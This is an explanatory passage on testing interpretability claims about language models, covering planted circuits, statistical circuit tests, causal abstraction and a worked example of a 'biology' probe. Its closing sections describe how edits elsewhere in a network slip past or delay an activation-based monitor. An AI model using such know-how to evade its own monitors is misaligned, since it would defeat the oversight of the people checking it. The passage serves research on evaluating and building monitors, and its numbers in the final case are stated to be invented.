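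The way they planted memories was artificial in other ways too. Each copy of the model learned only one sentence, so the new memory didn't have to share neurons with other new memories. Boglioni and colleagues point out that the training also included no general text. Ordinary text would have kept adjusting the weights for other uses, which might have made the changes harder to spot.

The "correct" answer also leaves out neurons that the model needs. It includes only the chosen neurons, the only ones whose weights changed, but the model also needs frozen neurons that already dealt with grammar and viruses to reproduce a sentence about a coronavirus variant. The test counts a method as wrong if it selects one of those frozen neurons.

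Planted answers can also be harder to find. In the experiment with invented people described earlier, Boglioni and colleagues mixed the personal details with billions of tokens of ordinary text and spread each group's details over individually chosen weights. They also trained a classifier to recognise the chosen weights from their values, and it did hardly better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438). The unlearning methods they tested changed the right weights barely more often than chance, even though they scored each method by the measure that suited it best.

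This result is compatible with the 80% recall because the two experiments measured different things. Chang and colleagues tested methods that try to identify neurons. Boglioni and colleagues looked at which weights an unlearning method changed, and a method can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it. They also didn't run causal tracing themselves. For the method based on it, they used the layers that earlier researchers had recommended. Their result is good evidence that successful unlearning doesn't reveal where a fact is stored, but much weaker evidence that localisation methods fail, because a real network probably doesn't store a fact in randomly scattered single weights.

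Boglioni and colleagues explain that it would be circular to locate a fact in an ordinary model with the best available method and treat the result as the correct answer. Other methods would then score well just by agreeing with the first one.

### Finding a planted circuit

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together perform a task. Following an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, *MIB* includes a transformer trained to complete the sentences about Mary and John through a circuit specified in advance. Each method scores every connection, and an AUROC measures how well the scores identify the circuit's connections.

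For ordinary models, where nobody knows the circuit, *MIB* measures how well the selected connections reproduce the model's behaviour. Everything outside the circuit C gets its value from a different input, and

f = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference between two answers. If f = 1, the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. The final score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. The table compares the two measures on the same task.

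| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, distance (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, value from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Comparing components' vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
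| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because exact patching is slow and was therefore run on few examples, and adds that patching connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. Too few examples should make the scores noisy and push the AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. But random scores also missed 0.5, and this was one small test on one circuit, so the result isn't enough to conclude that exact patching tends to score connections outside the circuit above those in it.

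The GPT-2 column is biased towards methods that replace connections with values from another input during their search, because the evaluation does the same. On the planted circuit, using the mean instead worked slightly better.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight ways of finding circuits. Combining several methods' scores helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Discarding these connections matched or beat the earlier methods on most tasks, but it did much worse than simple attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09. The published results give no planted-circuit scores for the new methods, so they show better imitation of the model but not necessarily better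 recovery of a known circuit.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A circuit that somebody has already proposed needs a test with a stated error rate. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence. On a random example, the circuit alone and the whole model should each outperform the other about half the time. The circuit fails if its share is convincingly more than 10 percentage points from one half.
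- Independence. With the circuit removed, the remaining network's score on an example should reveal nothing about the original model's score on it.
- Minimality. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than most connections on random paths that the tester adds to it.

They checked the tests on two circuits made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes how often a symbol occurs. They then tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

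| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John sentences | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs show that a correct circuit can pass, but not how often a flawed one would. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the tester finds no convincing difference, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often flawed circuits pass for this reason. A tester who reports a pass should also report the smallest flaw that the data could have revealed.

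The independence test comes closest of the three to testing exclusivity. Ordinary ablation shows only that performance falls. The independence test also checks whether the damaged network still does relatively well on the examples the original network handled best. If it does, some of the relevant information probably survives outside the circuit. Passing the test is evidence only about the network's current weights, so it doesn't replace retraining.

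A circuit that fails the ideal tests can still be useful. In a milder test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it reproduces the model better than 90% of random circuits do. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly contain something important. They aren't exact, though, because about 20% of the connections in the first and 50% of those in the second could be removed without making the circuit reproduce the model less well.

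With replacement values from a similar input, removing either of these two circuits did *more* damage than removing the whole model, but this didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit. This seems right, since the ranking depends on the replacement value.

### Matching a network to a causal model

These circuit tests show whether some components perform a task, but not what any of them represents. Causal abstraction is a standard for claims about what a component represents. The tester writes a causal model, a step-by-step account of the task with named variables, and matches each variable to a region of the network. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching region.

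*MIB* uses the example of carrying the one in addition. In 17 + 25 = 42, adding the last digits produces a carry of 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the tester gives the first sum the carry from the second, the account predicts 32. The tester then copies the proposed region's activity from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 and checks whether the network also answers 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the predicted one.

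This is a stricter version of the swaps described earlier because the account predicts one exact answer. A patch that merely disrupts the network might change the answer from 42 to 51, which would change its behaviour without supporting the claim.

The region need not be a set of neurons. The tester can first transform the activations h with an invertible function F, swap some coordinates of F(h) and transform the result back. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a rotation. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

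| Variable | Whole activation vector | Distributed alignment search | The same search trained with a non-linear step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| A city's country | 47% | 58% | 70% |
| A city's language | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| The carry in addition | 35% | 54% | 53% |

The search found a much better match than copying everything did, but the score for the carry was only 65% even in the best layer. The model may add in some other way, or the search may have missed the carry, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

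The non-linear step improved the city scores by 9 to 12 points, but this is hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues cite an objection from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) that non-linear mappings are flexible enough to locate potentially any feature, including ones the network doesn't have.

For example, suppose a network has memorised every two-digit sum and never computes a carry. A flexible enough F could work like a lookup table. When the tester combines "17 + 25" with "carry 0", the table could return an activation almost identical to the one for 15 + 17. The network would then answer 32, as the account predicts. But the tester would have learned nothing about how the network adds, because the table would have found a sum with the right answer.

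It is unclear how much this undermines the new scores. The team that submitted the method used the non-linear step only during training, and a much more flexible version scored about the same on the three city variables (83%, 70% and 72%). If flexibility alone had produced the improvement, the more flexible version should probably have scored higher. Arad and colleagues still call for further controls to show that the concepts are in the model rather than in the mapping.

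A practical safeguard is to limit the mapping before seeing any results, for example by allowing only rotations, and to run the same search with an account known to be wrong. If the wrong account fits equally well, the match isn't evidence for the proposed one. Testing a stated set of forty neurons avoids this problem because it requires no learned mapping, but it may miss a concept that lies along a direction involving other neurons.

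### Which evidence each decision needs

No single score covers all five claims, and few users need all five. The table lists what to require before relying on a region for each of three purposes.

| | Monitor the region | Delete the region | Rewrite the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims required** | Readable; also exclusive if the monitor must never miss | Necessary, exclusive, specific | Sufficient, specific |
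| **Tests** | Probe new kinds of text; change the behaviour from outside the region and see whether the probe detects it | Ablation; retraining on the target | Swaps of natural activity, repeated with new wordings and tasks |
| **Controls** | Shuffled labels; inputs with the correlate but not the concept | Random regions matched for size and influence; a model that never learned the target | Matched random regions; a source with the same value of the concept; rival concepts |
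| **What counts as failure** | More misses or false alarms than the limit set beforehand | Other abilities fall as much, or the lost ability returns faster than the never-trained model learns it | Random regions do as well, the answer changes to something other than the predicted one, or unrelated answers change |
| **Weakest link** | Behaviour that bypasses the region | Recovery methods that nobody tried | Contexts that nobody tested |

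The controls for monitoring deliberately omit matched random regions. If forty random neurons reveal the subject of a text as well as the proposed forty do, the proposed neurons are not special, but they may still work as a detector. The comparison matters only when someone claims that the detector reads from *the* place where the network represents the subject.

Any detector can still miss changes made elsewhere in the network, such as Wang and Veitch's edits at random attention heads.

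Tests of deletion usually lack a comparison model that never learned the target. Developers who train their own models can build a small one by filtering the target out of its training data. Someone testing another company's model usually can't do this, and should claim only that a particular amount of retraining didn't restore the ability.

Rewriting is most likely to fail when the context changes, as it did in Quirke's stress test of attention heads. For later experiments, Quirke set validity checks in advance and treated a failed check as no evidence in either direction. One of those experiments, on Llama, failed its checks, so Quirke didn't count it as a second negative result.

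If a tester is 90% confident in each of the three claims needed for deletion, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. The errors may well be related, so this is a rough figure, but three fairly convincing tests can still leave a sizeable chance that the deletion won't work as intended.

### An invented case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team reports that the forty neurons encode whether a text is about biology. The team recorded the neurons' activity while the model read biology textbooks, then copied it in while the model read 200 new geology passages. The model turned to biology in 30% of the passages, compared with 2% when the team left the activity alone. An optimised edit to the same neurons raised this to 88%. Both results look like evidence that the forty neurons control the subject.

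A second team repeats the experiments on 99 random sets of forty neurons from the same block. They match the sets for influence on ordinary text and tune every edit separately.

| Measure | The forty neurons | Average of the random sets | Random sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap turns the text to biology | 30% | 27% | 34 |
| Edit turns the text to biology | 88% | 86% | 41 |
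| Probe accuracy on new texts | 94% | 93% | 38 |

The chance that a random set would do at least as well as the proposed one is about (34 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 35%, for the swap, and 42% for the edit. The effects are real, but they are not good evidence that biology is located in these forty neurons in particular. The whole block may still be important. If biology is spread throughout it, any influential set of forty could carry part of the signal. The first team could test a new claim about the block by comparing it with other blocks on new texts.

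No evidence supports deletion, because nobody has removed the neurons or retrained the model, and the results from the random sets suggest that plenty of useful information would remain. The evidence for rewriting is also weak, because the swap works in only 6% of cases when the second team takes the activity from forum posts about biology instead of textbooks. Much of the original effect seems to have come from textbook style.

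Monitoring is still possible, since the probe doesn't have to read from a special place. But its 94% accuracy was measured on textbook passages. On casual texts about biology mixed with textbook passages about other subjects, it detects 81% of the biology texts and wrongly flags 22% of the rest. If one text in 100 is about biology, 10,000 texts would produce 81 correct alarms and 2,178 false ones, too many for people to keep checking.

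Suppose the team retrains the probe on varied writing and tests it on another new set of texts. It detects the concept in 90% of the texts that contain it and raises false alarms on 1% of those that don't. At these rates, the same 10,000 texts would produce 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, few enough that a human reviewer could check them all.

The second team then makes the model write about biology by editing other neurons in the same block. At the token where the edit begins, it can't affect the forty neurons, because they receive their input before the block adds anything to the residual stream. They respond only after biology words have appeared in the text, so the alarm comes 12 words late on average. That is too late to stop the first sentence but acceptable for reviewing finished documents. The team can use the forty neurons for such reviews, provided it stops saying that biology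 is located there.
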